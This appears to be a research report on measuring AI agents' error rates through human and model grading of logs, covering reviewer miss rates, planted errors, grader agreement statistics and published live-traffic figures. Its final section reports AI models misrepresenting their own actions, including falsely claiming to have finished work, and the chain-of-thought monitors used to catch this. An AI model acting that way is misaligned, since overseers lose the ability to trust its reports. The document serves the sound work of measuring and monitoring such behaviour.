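Reviewers did worst in the experiment that most resembled reading agent logs. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) generated a paper about a research project that AI agents had carried out, and planted 36 errors that misrepresented the code or logs. Four reviewers each had an hour with the paper and the code. Only one of their 21 findings matched a planted error, so the average reviewer found less than 1% of the 36. Some of the other 20 findings may have been real errors that nobody planted, and an hour is little time to check a large codebase.

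Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of studies on automated medical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people corrected notes made by speech recognition. Errors were common in those notes, and a reviewer can check a note against what the speaker said.

Comparable experiments on lawyers and accountants are hard to find. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found over 1,000 court filings that contained fabricated citations. People evidently let these citations through, but nobody knows how many others they caught before filing.

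### Rare errors are easier to miss

In Biro's experiment, 22% of the drafts were wrong, as were about a quarter of the ratings in EduPanel. In the running example, only one run in 200 is wrong, and experts may do worse when errors are that rare.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage search. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

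In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the normal screening workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cancer cases only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing a planted case. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during screening.

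The radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study, so the setting changed along with the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues think motivation is unlikely to explain the difference, because the radiologists should have tried harder when the patients seemed real.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people miss rare targets. People who rarely find anything may stop searching sooner, or become less willing to call an ambiguous case a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to lapses of attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also mentions a habit of answering "no" too quickly. This habit probably matters less for a log that takes 20 minutes to read.

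Detection depends on how rare each kind of target is, as well as on the overall rate of targets. In a baggage-screening game described in Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the 5,000 wrong runs in the running example are split evenly among ten kinds of error, each kind appears in 0.05% of runs.

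*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

### Rare errors can also widen the definition

Rarity can also make reviewers flag too many cases. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare after the first 200, people started to call purple dots blue. Warning them that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent this, and neither did paying them to stay consistent.

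In another of their experiments, participants read 240 proposals for scientific studies and decided which ones to allow. After 96 proposals, the researchers reduced the share of unethical ones, and participants began to reject ambiguous proposals that they would have accepted earlier.

Graders of agent logs might also begin counting minor flaws as errors when serious errors become rarer. Suppose an operator fixes an agent's worst faults and the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%. If graders then count minor flaws in another 1% of runs as errors, they will report a rate of 1.5%, which hides most of the improvement.

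In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to identify abnormal blood cells, and reduced the share of abnormal cells from 50% to 20% partway through. When participants were told after each image whether they were right, both groups became less willing to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group's willingness to do so changed significantly.

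People who already know that targets are rare can show the low-prevalence effect even without feedback. Lyu and colleagues consider this effect more consistent than concept change. Concept change appears mainly when people get no feedback, don't know how common targets are and have no clear standard to apply.

### From images to logs

An expert reading logs usually gets no feedback and often has to judge borderline cases, which makes concept change more likely. But the expert probably also knows that errors are rare, which makes them easier to miss. It is hard to predict which effect will be stronger, and both could occur in the same audit: experts could overlook subtle errors and also object to harmless details.

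Reading a log also differs from searching an image. A mammogram shows the cancer, if only faintly, but a log may contain no sign of the error. An expert also often has to compare log entries many steps apart. Giving up early seems at least as tempting with a long log as with an image. However, no experiment seems to have varied how often errors occur while experts read agent logs, so the 30% miss rate from mammography is only a plausible assumption for log readers.

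The effect could still influence how an operator presents its sample. In the best split of 1,000 readings, 149 logs come from the flagged group and 851 from the passed group. If experts read the passed logs separately, they would see almost no errors, and each error they missed would lower the estimate by about 1,150 wrong runs. The operator can avoid this by shuffling the two groups together and hiding the model grader's verdicts. About 2% of the logs in the combined set would come from wrong runs.

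### What experts' mistakes do to the estimate

Suppose 0.5% of runs are wrong, and experts miss 30% of those but never object to a correct run. Even a perfectly random sample will then give an error rate of 0.35% on average. The confidence interval doesn't account for the missed errors. If experts read 19,000 random logs, about 95 of the runs will be wrong and the experts will report about 67. The 95% interval will run from 0.27% to 0.45%, which excludes the true rate.

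Errors that experts miss also make the model grader look better than it is. If the 1,500 errors that experts would miss are all among the 2,000 that the grader passes, the grader flags 3,000 of the 3,500 errors that experts would recognise. Its sensitivity appears to be 86%, but it is really 60% (3,000 of 5,000).

False alarms push the estimate up. The table shows the error rate that experts would report, on average, when the true rate is 0.5%.

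| Wrong runs caught | No correct runs flagged | 0.15% flagged | 1% flagged | 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50% | 0.65% | 1.50% | 10.45% |
| 70% | 0.35% | 0.50% | 1.35% | 10.30% |
| 33% | 0.17% | 0.32% | 1.16% | 10.12% |

Experts who miss 30% of errors and wrongly flag 0.15% of correct runs get the right error rate only because these mistakes happen to cancel out. If they wrongly flagged 10% of correct runs, the rate from EduPanel, nearly every error they reported would be a false alarm.

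False alarms are much easier to correct than misses. If experts catch 70% of errors and flag 1% of correct runs, they will flag about 13 runs in 1,000, and a colleague can recheck all 13. Finding the misses would mean rereading the logs of the other 987. An operator who rechecks only the flagged runs will therefore tend to underestimate the error rate.

### Measuring experts with planted errors

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method for routine quality checks. An operator could do something similar by copying logs of correct runs, changing a figure or removing a tool call in each copy, and mixing the copies into the experts' sample. It would exclude the altered logs from the estimate and use them only to measure what share of the errors the experts catch. If experts never flag correct runs, the operator can then correct for missed errors as it would with a model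 grader, by dividing 0.35% by 0.7.

The correction's accuracy depends on how accurately the catch rate is measured. If experts miss 15 of 50 planted errors, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. The corrected error rate would then be between 0.43% and 0.63%, even if the 0.35% had no sampling error. At 20 minutes per log, those 50 planted errors would add about 17 hours of reading. The operator could also include some correct but borderline logs and reuse them with new graders, or with the same graders after a long gap. If the graders flag more of them than before, their definition of an error has probably widened.

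Planted errors can also improve experts' performance by making errors less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. For half of the students, they scattered 50 extra displays with a known T among 250 ordinary ones and showed the students the T after each answer. For the other half, they grouped the extra displays in the middle, and only half of those displays had a T. Both methods helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Airports use a similar system that projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners.

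In a second experiment, students searched for two letters, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Planting false confirmations might therefore do little to help experts find wrong counts. Earlier results were also less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies and that only one, bursts of common targets with feedback, raised detection, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

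An operator should also avoid applying a catch rate measured under one set of conditions to another. Adding 50 planted errors to 1,000 random logs raises the share of wrong runs from 0.5% to about 5%. If experts become more alert as a result, the measured catch rate applies to the real logs in that batch but not to batches without planted errors.

Asking experts to be more careful may not help much. Becker and colleagues list several measures that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect in earlier studies, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't yet looked at.

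### Checking sources and working out the answer

Reviewers find more errors when they can look things up. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on drafts that each contained one wrong figure, such as a number from another period or company. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each result is based on 25 drafts. The study didn't test people, but they also couldn't recognise a plausible wrong figure without a source.

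People don't always check, even when they can. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists who evaluated reviews of research papers noted that AI reviewers had found problems by opening the papers' code. One scientist remarked that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened it.

Reviewers may also check the wrong things. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing people how uncertain an AI model was about its answers. Without this information, people did not check wrong answers significantly more or less than right ones. When shown the uncertainty of the whole answer, they reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Showing uncertainty helps only if the model is less certain when it is wrong, so reviewers would still miss errors the model made with confidence.

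If experts have to check certain records for every log, those checks don't depend on whether the experts suspect an error. For the hotel booking, they would open the special-requests field even if the agent's message looked normal.

Another remedy is to have the expert do the task before seeing the agent's result. An expert who queries the gene database with the correct filter can then see that the agent's count is wrong, but one who misnames the filter as the agent did will get the same wrong number. This method takes longer than reading a log, so an operator might use it on a small random subset of the sample to estimate how many errors experts miss when they only read the log.

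There is little evidence for this remedy. Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers submit their own comments before seeing a model's, but they didn't test the idea. In EduPanel, the experts had their own ratings to compare with the AI's and still caught fewer than half of the planted errors.

### Help from a model

Queen and colleagues gave a second group of four reviewers an AI assistant that could search the complete records of the research project. These reviewers found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 in the group without the assistant. Of their 33 findings, 14 matched a planted error. Reviewers could also reject the assistant's mistakes, as when one pointed to evidence against a numerical error it had reported and the assistant withdrew the claim.

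The groups were small, and the second had access to records that the first lacked, so the assistant may not account for all of the improvement. Even with this help, the reviewers found only about a tenth of the 36 errors in the hour they had.

Tufano and colleagues found no such benefit with ChatGPT Plus, which then used GPT-4. Developers who started from its review found a median of half the planted problems, the same as those working alone. ChatGPT had already identified 42% of the problems on average, so the developers added few of their own. They kept 89% of its comments and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. Across all reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working alone. The extra issues they reported were mostly minor. But with only 24 reviews per group, the results are compatible with ChatGPT halving or doubling the odds of finding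 a problem.

The researchers gave a third group of developers a review that listed every planted problem and was presented as AI-generated. These developers usually reported all the problems but saved no time. A much better model could therefore help reviewers find more errors, as long as they still check its false alarms, which can be numerous. In tests by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson on legal texts with planted citation errors, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but only about 41% of its flags were right, judging by its published scores.

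Assistance is a particular problem when an operator is estimating an error rate, because the correction methods rely on experts' verdicts to reveal the model grader's mistakes. Experts who accept all the grader's verdicts reproduce its inflated raw count, and experts who check only the runs it flagged miss the same errors it did. To avoid both problems, the operator can have experts record a verdict before they see the model's comments and record any later change separately.

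### Which errors people and models find

Few studies give people and models the same errors to find. In Tufano's experiment, ChatGPT found 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers working alone found a median of 50%. But ChatGPT missed some serious ones, including a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. Newer models would probably do better.

More recent tests suggest that models are good at finding familiar bugs but unreliable when a bug requires specialist knowledge. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every attempt. For bugs that depended on knowledge of the field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate rates between known points, and in all five attempts the AI reviewer raised a different issue and declared the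 function correct. The study had no human group, but a specialist who knew which method the field uses would have had a clear advantage.

People should also do better when the right answer depends on what a customer meant or how a company normally does things. Models are better suited to comparing hundreds of log entries, which people may not have the time or patience to do.

Omissions are hard for both AI models and human experts to notice. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in research papers. Each AI system caught between 30 and 71 of them, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. *For the record* likewise warns that clinicians may find it especially hard to notice what is missing from an AI-written note. A model or an expert checking an agent's log is more likely to notice a missing step when given a list of the changes the request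 required, written before either reads the log.

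## Repeated ratings: what disagreement between graders reveals

Planted errors only show how often experts miss the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To learn about other kinds, an operator can have two experts grade the same logs without seeing each other's verdicts.

In *Catching One in Five*, two annotators read 80 conversations between customers and an agent that takes food and drink orders, and marked the ones with a defect. They used the same written definitions and did not see the model grader's verdicts.

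| | Second annotator flagged | Second annotator passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator flagged | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| First annotator passed | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| Total | 9 | 71 | 80 |

The annotators gave the same verdict on 72 of the 80 conversations, or 90%. But in 64 of those 72, neither saw anything wrong. Of the 16 conversations that at least one of them flagged, they agreed on only half.

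### Why kappa falls when errors are rare

The formula for kappa is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first annotator flagged 18.75% of the conversations and the second flagged 11.25%. They agreed on 90% of the conversations. If they had flagged conversations at random at those rates, both would have flagged 2.1% and both would have passed 72.1%, so chance agreement is 74.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.742) / (1 − 0.742), or 0.61. If each had flagged half of the conversations, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. The 95% interval for the 0.61 is wide, from 0.33 to 0.83, because the annotators flagged so few conversations.

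Kappa can fall even when graders agree more often. In the study by Rosset and colleagues, outside annotators disagreed on 22 of 106 web-agent runs (the paper also gives 21), and on 18 after reading the Universal Verifier's reasons. Agreement rose from 79% to 83%, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53, because the annotators' changed verdicts left fewer runs marked as successes, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

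The effect is larger at the error rates that operators face. Suppose two graders each catch 70% of wrong runs, wrongly flag 1% of correct ones and err independently. If a fifth of the runs are wrong, their results closely match those of the two annotators.

| Measure | The 80 conversations | Invented graders, 20% of runs wrong | Same graders, 0.5% of runs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 98% |
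| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| AC1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Agreement on flags | 67% | 66% | 19% |
| Agreement on passes | 94% | 94% | 99% |

Kappa drops from 0.60 to 0.18 because about three-quarters of each grader's flags are false at the lower error rate, and two graders rarely raise the same false flag. If they never flagged a correct run, kappa would be about 0.7 at either error rate. A low kappa is therefore a good reason to distrust the flags, but it doesn't mean the graders have become worse at reading logs.

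The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative to kappa that stays high when one verdict is rare. It uses the same formula but sets chance agreement to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the two graders flag. For the 80 conversations, q is 15%, chance agreement is 25.5% and AC1 is 0.87. But AC1 can also be high for graders who are useless. Two people who each flag one run in 100 at random would have a kappa of zero and an AC1 of 0.98.

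Reporting agreement on flags and on passes separately is more informative. Agreement on flags is twice the number of shared flags divided by the two graders' total flags, here 16/24, or 67%. The same calculation for passes gives 128/136, or 94%. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of medical AI in Chinese, averages two such figures when it compares physicians, so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. The average alone is still not enough for an operator, because two graders could average close to 60% with only 20% agreement on flags.

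### Estimating what both readers missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. The same method, called capture-recapture, works on two sets of flags. Of the nine conversations that the second annotator flagged, the first had also flagged eight, or 89%. If the first annotator finds 89% of all defective conversations, the 15 they flagged imply a total of about 17:

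15 × 9 / 8 = 16.9

The two annotators flagged 16 conversations between them, and the method suggests that both missed about one more. The estimated defect rate is therefore 21%, compared with 19% from the first annotator alone and 11% from the second.

The formula assumes that every flag is correct. Seven of the eight disagreements concerned a real defect that one annotator had missed, which leaves one flag in doubt. Without it, the estimate falls to 15 or 16, depending on who raised it. False flags distort the estimate far more when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.5%, the estimate for the hypothetical graders above would be 7.1%, because each flag raised by only one grader increases the share of errors the other is assumed to miss. An operator should therefore check all flags against the records first and apply the formula only to confirmed errors, which in this example gives the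 correct 0.5%.

Capture-recapture also assumes that the two readers find errors independently, which fails when some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose 50 runs are wrong, and each reader has a 90% chance of catching any of 25 easy errors and a 10% chance of catching any of 25 hard ones. On average each reader finds 25 errors and they share 20.5, so the estimate is about 30 instead of 50. The estimate also leaves out errors that leave no trace in the log, like the misnamed gene query. It can be too high if one reader concentrates on figures and the other on policy, because they then share few findings. With two readers following the same instructions, an underestimate seems much more likely.

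The method needs a reasonable number of errors that both experts find. If 1,000 random logs contain five wrong runs, two experts who each catch 70% would both catch only two or three of them. The 149 flagged logs in the best split of 1,000 readings contain about 20 wrong runs, so double reading can be used to estimate how many errors experts miss there. That estimate doesn't cover the passed logs, where the remaining errors are probably harder to see.

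### How often experts agree

Agreement on agent logs varies widely. Rosset and colleagues cite 89.3% agreement among the experts who judged the web-agent runs in AgentRewardBench. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI graded runs by agents that operate computers, marking each rubric item as pass or fail and citing the steps that supported each label. For three agents, a second student independently graded 30% of the runs, and the two agreed on 89% to 99% of them, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.88. The detailed rubric and the requirement to cite evidence may have raised agreement, though the tasks also differed.

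High agreement is weaker evidence that labels are correct when graders start from the same draft analysis. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for labels on failed runs by coding agents. Two people reviewed every run in full and settled every label, but both started from an analysis by Claude Opus 4.6. If that analysis was wrong about a step and both people accepted the error, their shared mistake counts as agreement. Such shared mistakes would also make capture-recapture estimates from these labels unreliable.

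The clinicians in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) agreed with each other less often than most of these graders did. These psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental health situations and agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI calls this reliability fair but does not say how often the clinicians found replies undesirable, so we don't know how often they would have agreed by chance. The conversations were deliberately challenging, and clinicians would presumably agree more often about routine ones.

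*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, in which at least two physicians judged whether a reply met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. They considered criteria met 77% of the time, and random verdicts at that rate would have produced disagreement on about 35% of cases, so kappa is roughly 0.36. HealthBench's own analysis, which the paper cites, put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%.

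Disagreement on this scale would obscure an error rate of 0.5%. It is much easier to settle whether a hotel's special-requests field is empty than whether medical advice is good enough, so an operator should define errors by checkable facts wherever it can.

### Oversights, unclear instructions and different standards

When two graders disagree because one overlooked something, the disagreement can be settled by adjudication, in which a third person or the two graders together go back to the evidence and decide. Seven of the eight disagreements in the ordering-agent exercise came from one grader overlooking something. Adjudication takes little time when disagreements are few. At an error rate of 0.5%, the two invented graders would disagree on about 22 of 1,000 logs, which adds about seven hours of reading at 20 minutes per log. But they would also both miss 9% of the wrong runs, and an adjudicator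 who reads only the disagreements would never see those. The adjudicator should therefore also read a random sample of the logs that both graders passed.

Sometimes both graders have seen the same evidence but read the instructions differently. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where there is too little context to tell what somebody meant, from vagueness, where a concept in the instructions is poorly defined. Graders reviewing an agent's log can face both problems. They may not know which date a customer meant by asking to move a booking "to next Friday", or which errors count as "significant" under a rule that tells them to flag significant errors.

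Clearer definitions can make graders agree much more often. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) sorted reported agent failures by type, cause and stage. In a pilot, kappa was only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between categories were unclear. They revised the definitions and rules, and a second annotator then labelled 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from research papers without seeing the earlier labels. This time kappa was between 0.61 and 0.79, depending on the label.

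Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, had three experts label 50 runs by research agents and refined the categories over five rounds, until kappa reached 0.85. The team appears to have used the same 50 runs in every round, so agreement on new runs could be lower. The experts agreed more easily on failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the report, than on failures of judgement. An operator who revises a rubric should test the new version on fresh logs and regrade a sample of old ones before comparing the new error rate with an earlier one.

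Missing information also makes graders disagree more often. Physicians split on 28.0% of HealthBench cases where the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording. They split on 13.4% of cases where the information was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, and on 13.2% of cases with no marked uncertainty. This suggests that an operator should give graders the customer's history and the relevant records before concluding that the graders' standards can't be reconciled.

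Even so, the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences in the physicians' overall strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Most of the variation was specific to the case, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how much of it came from physicians grading inconsistently. They cite a study in which pathologists reviewed the same biopsy with atypia, a borderline finding, at two different times and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. An operator can check for this inconsistency by having experts regrade some of the logs they graded a few weeks earlier.

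Some disagreements remain after all of this, because two competent experts can agree on every fact and still give different verdicts. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where the NeurIPS 2025 conference will take place. Experts may disagree about whether an answer is wrong if it leaves out the secondary venue in Mexico City. Another user wants a table booked through Resy, and the agent books it through OpenTable. The operator may be entitled to settle such cases with a rule, as Rosset and colleagues did for their graders. If it has no good grounds for choosing one, it should report a range. Suppose 4,000 of a million runs are wrong by every expert's standard and another 2,000 only by a stricter one. The error rate is then 0.4% to 0.6%, and further reading will not narrow that range.

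### When a grader could defend either verdict

A single grader may also find both verdicts reasonable, but ordinary grading forms hide this. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from inattention and from real differences in interpretation. They point out that a grader who has to choose "yes" or "no" will habitually favor one answer when in doubt, and that people and models may favor different answers.

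Suppose three experts all think the incomplete conference answer could pass or fail, and all give the agent the benefit of the doubt. Their three "correct" verdicts look the same as those for a flawless answer. If the model grader flags the run, the operator records a false positive, even though every expert would have considered the flag reasonable. Prediction-powered inference and similar corrections rely on the same forced verdicts, so they don't remove the problem.

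The alternative is to ask graders for every verdict they could defend, which Guerdan and colleagues call a response set, or to add an option such as "could be either". The share of runs that graders consider definitely wrong is then the low end of a range for the error rate, and adding the runs that could be either gives the high end. In simulations, one rating per item with this extra option was as useful for choosing a model grader as three ratings without it. A later version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In that version, model graders chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

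### Any, most or all

An operator who has several graders review each log still has to decide how many must flag a run before it counts as wrong. In the ordering-agent exercise, 20% of the conversations counted as defective if one annotator's flag was enough, and 10% if both annotators had to flag them.

The gap can be much wider. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) ran two automatic detectors over 1.5 million messages from users of AI models, one for hostile phrases and the other a general filter for harassment and hate. At least one detector flagged 3.0% of the messages, but both flagged only 3,240, or 0.2%. Agreement was low (a kappa of 0.12) mostly because the detectors had different targets, since the filter often flagged requests for offensive text that wasn't aimed at the model. After using a language model to check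 samples of the flags, Zeng and colleagues estimated that users mistreated the model in 0.9% of messages, which is higher than the share both detectors flagged and lower than the share at least one flagged.

The best rule depends on what kind of mistakes graders make. The table shows the rates that three independent graders would report, on average, if 0.5% of runs were wrong and each grader caught 70% of them.

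| Rule | Each wrongly flags 1% of correct runs | No false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 3.44% | 0.49% |
| One grader alone | 1.35% | 0.35% |
| At least two of the three | 0.42% | 0.39% |
| All three | 0.17% | 0.17% |

The majority rule does well in the first column because independent false flags seldom coincide. It also prevents one unusually strict or careless grader from deciding the result, even if the operator doesn't know who that grader is. If two graders read every log, the third can read only those on which they disagree without changing the result.

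But majority voting works poorly for errors that most graders overlook. If each grader has a 10% chance of noticing an error, a majority of three will catch it 2.8% of the time and a majority of five only 0.9% of the time, while at least one of the five will notice it 41% of the time. In the ordering-agent exercise, counting only the conversations that both annotators flagged would have missed seven real defects. Where graders' standards differ, a majority vote also marks a defensible minority view as a mistake. Borgohain and Mariathas object to single "correct" labels because a model that agrees with the minority physician then appears to be wrong.

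Dawid and Skene's latent class model can also weight graders' votes instead of counting them equally. It usually starts from the majority verdicts and uses them to estimate each grader's sensitivity and false positive rate. It then recalculates the probability that each run is wrong, giving more weight to graders who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose one of three graders is a specialist who catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags one correct run in 1,000, while the other two each catch half of errors and wrongly flag 5% of correct runs. At an error rate of 0.5%, a run that only the specialist flags has a 56% chance of being wrong, and a run that only the other two flag has a 5% chance. A majority vote would label the first run correct and the second wrong.

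These weights are only as accurate as the estimates behind them, and a random sample of 1,000 logs with five wrong runs is far too small to estimate three people's sensitivities. The model also assumes that every run has one true verdict. If two lenient experts and one strict one disagree about what counts as wrong, the model will probably count the strict expert's extra objections as false alarms.

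For rare errors, it seems best to check the records whenever even one grader flags a run, and to count the run if the records confirm the error. A majority vote is more appropriate for cases that the records can't settle. The operator should then keep each grader's verdict and publish the rates of runs flagged by any grader, by a majority, and by all graders, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the rule.

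## Rates measured in live traffic by AI companies

AI companies face the same problem as other operators, but they have far more traffic and use their own models as graders. OpenAI has published several error rates based on ChatGPT conversations. Most are measured per reply instead of per run, and they come mainly from chat, where long tasks with many tool calls are less common than in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

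### Factual errors in ChatGPT's replies

For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report that accompanied the model's release in August 2025, staff took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had four models answer them with web browsing switched on. A model grader with web access then extracted the factual claims from each reply and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI reported these results:

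| Model | Claims with any error | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (its predecessor) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

A reply from gpt-5-thinking contains about 7.5 claims. If 4.5% of claims were wrong and the errors were independent, 29% of replies would contain at least one error. Only 4.8% contain a major error, so most errors must be minor or concentrated in a few replies. An operator who counted every error, not just major ones, could report a rate up to six times as high from the same replies.

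To validate its grader, OpenAI had people judge the claims the grader had extracted. Their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of the claims. Staff who reviewed the disagreements concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

The validation set probably contained a much larger share of suspected errors than ordinary replies do. The grader rejected only 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims. If people disagreed with it on 25% of a random sample of those claims, at least 20.5% of the sample would have to be claims that the grader accepted and people rejected. People would then have found far more errors than the grader did, which seems unlikely. If the set did overrepresent suspected errors, we can't infer much from the 75% agreement about how often the grader wrongly rejects an ordinary claim. Even rare mistakes of this kind would affect the final rate a lot.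 If the grader marked just 0.5% of correct claims as major errors, it would find a false major error in about 3.5% of replies with no errors.

The gap between the two models' rates is more reliable than either rate. Even if every flag on gpt-5-thinking's replies were false, and the grader falsely flagged o3's replies equally often, about 18% of o3's replies would still contain a major error.

OpenAI's more recent figures on factual errors, in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), don't extend this series because they come from tests on conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Such conversations are good for comparing models, but OpenAI expects error rates on them to be much higher than in ordinary use. Here too, the results depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per reply. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23%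 more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its replies were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims per reply.

### False statements about the model's own work

The GPT-5 card also gives a rate for deception, which OpenAI defines as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, including by falsely claiming to have finished work. OpenAI used a language model as a monitor to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In a representative set of conversations, the monitor flagged 2.1% of replies from gpt-5-thinking and 4.8% of those from o3.

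OpenAI tested the monitor on an internal dataset of deceptive and honest conversations and estimated a precision of 81% and a sensitivity of 84%. If both figures held in live traffic, the correction would be simple. Multiplying the flagged share by precision removes the false flags, and dividing by sensitivity adds back the misses:

2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84 = 2.0%

The monitor's false positives and missed deceptions nearly cancel out. But precision depends on how common deception is in the test data, and OpenAI doesn't give that share. If half of the test conversations were deceptive, the monitor must have wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones to reach 81% precision with 84% sensitivity. In live traffic it flagged only 2.1% of all replies, so its false positive rate there can't have been higher than about 2.1%. The false positive rates in the test and in live traffic can match only if fewer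 than about one in ten test conversations were deceptive.

We therefore know only that the live false positive rate is between zero and 2.1%. The table shows the Rogan–Gladen correction at several values in that range, with sensitivity kept at 84%.

| False positive rate in live traffic | Deceptive replies, gpt-5-thinking | Deceptive replies, o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| 0.4% | 2.0% | 5.3% |
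| 1% | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 3.4% |

If the monitor's error rates are the same for both models, o3 is worse in every row, and the true gap is at least as wide as the published one. The true rate for gpt-5-thinking could be almost anything up to 2.5%, or higher if the monitor's sensitivity in live traffic is below 84%. OpenAI could narrow this range by having people read 200 randomly chosen flags from live traffic, which would measure the monitor's precision to within about six percentage points.

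The rate also covers a different set of replies from the plausible errors an operator wants to count. Some flags are for minor matters, such as a model deciding not to cite sources when its instructions require them, often because no relevant source existed. The figures would also leave out a wrong count from an agent that misnames a database filter and believes its answer, because that agent isn't deceiving anyone.

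Tests that provoke deception give much higher rates. When OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking coding tasks with an obstacle it could not overcome, 17% of its responses were deceptive, about eight times the share the monitor flagged in representative conversations. On the same tasks, 47% of o3's responses were deceptive.

### Forecasting live rates from old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., June 2026) describes how OpenAI estimates such rates before releasing a model. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and deletes everything after each one. The new model then writes the next reply.

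An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers then fix a grading instruction for each behaviour they want to measure, so that they can't adjust it to suit the results, and count how often the grader flags that behaviour. Once the model is in use, they run the same grader on its live replies and compare the two rates.

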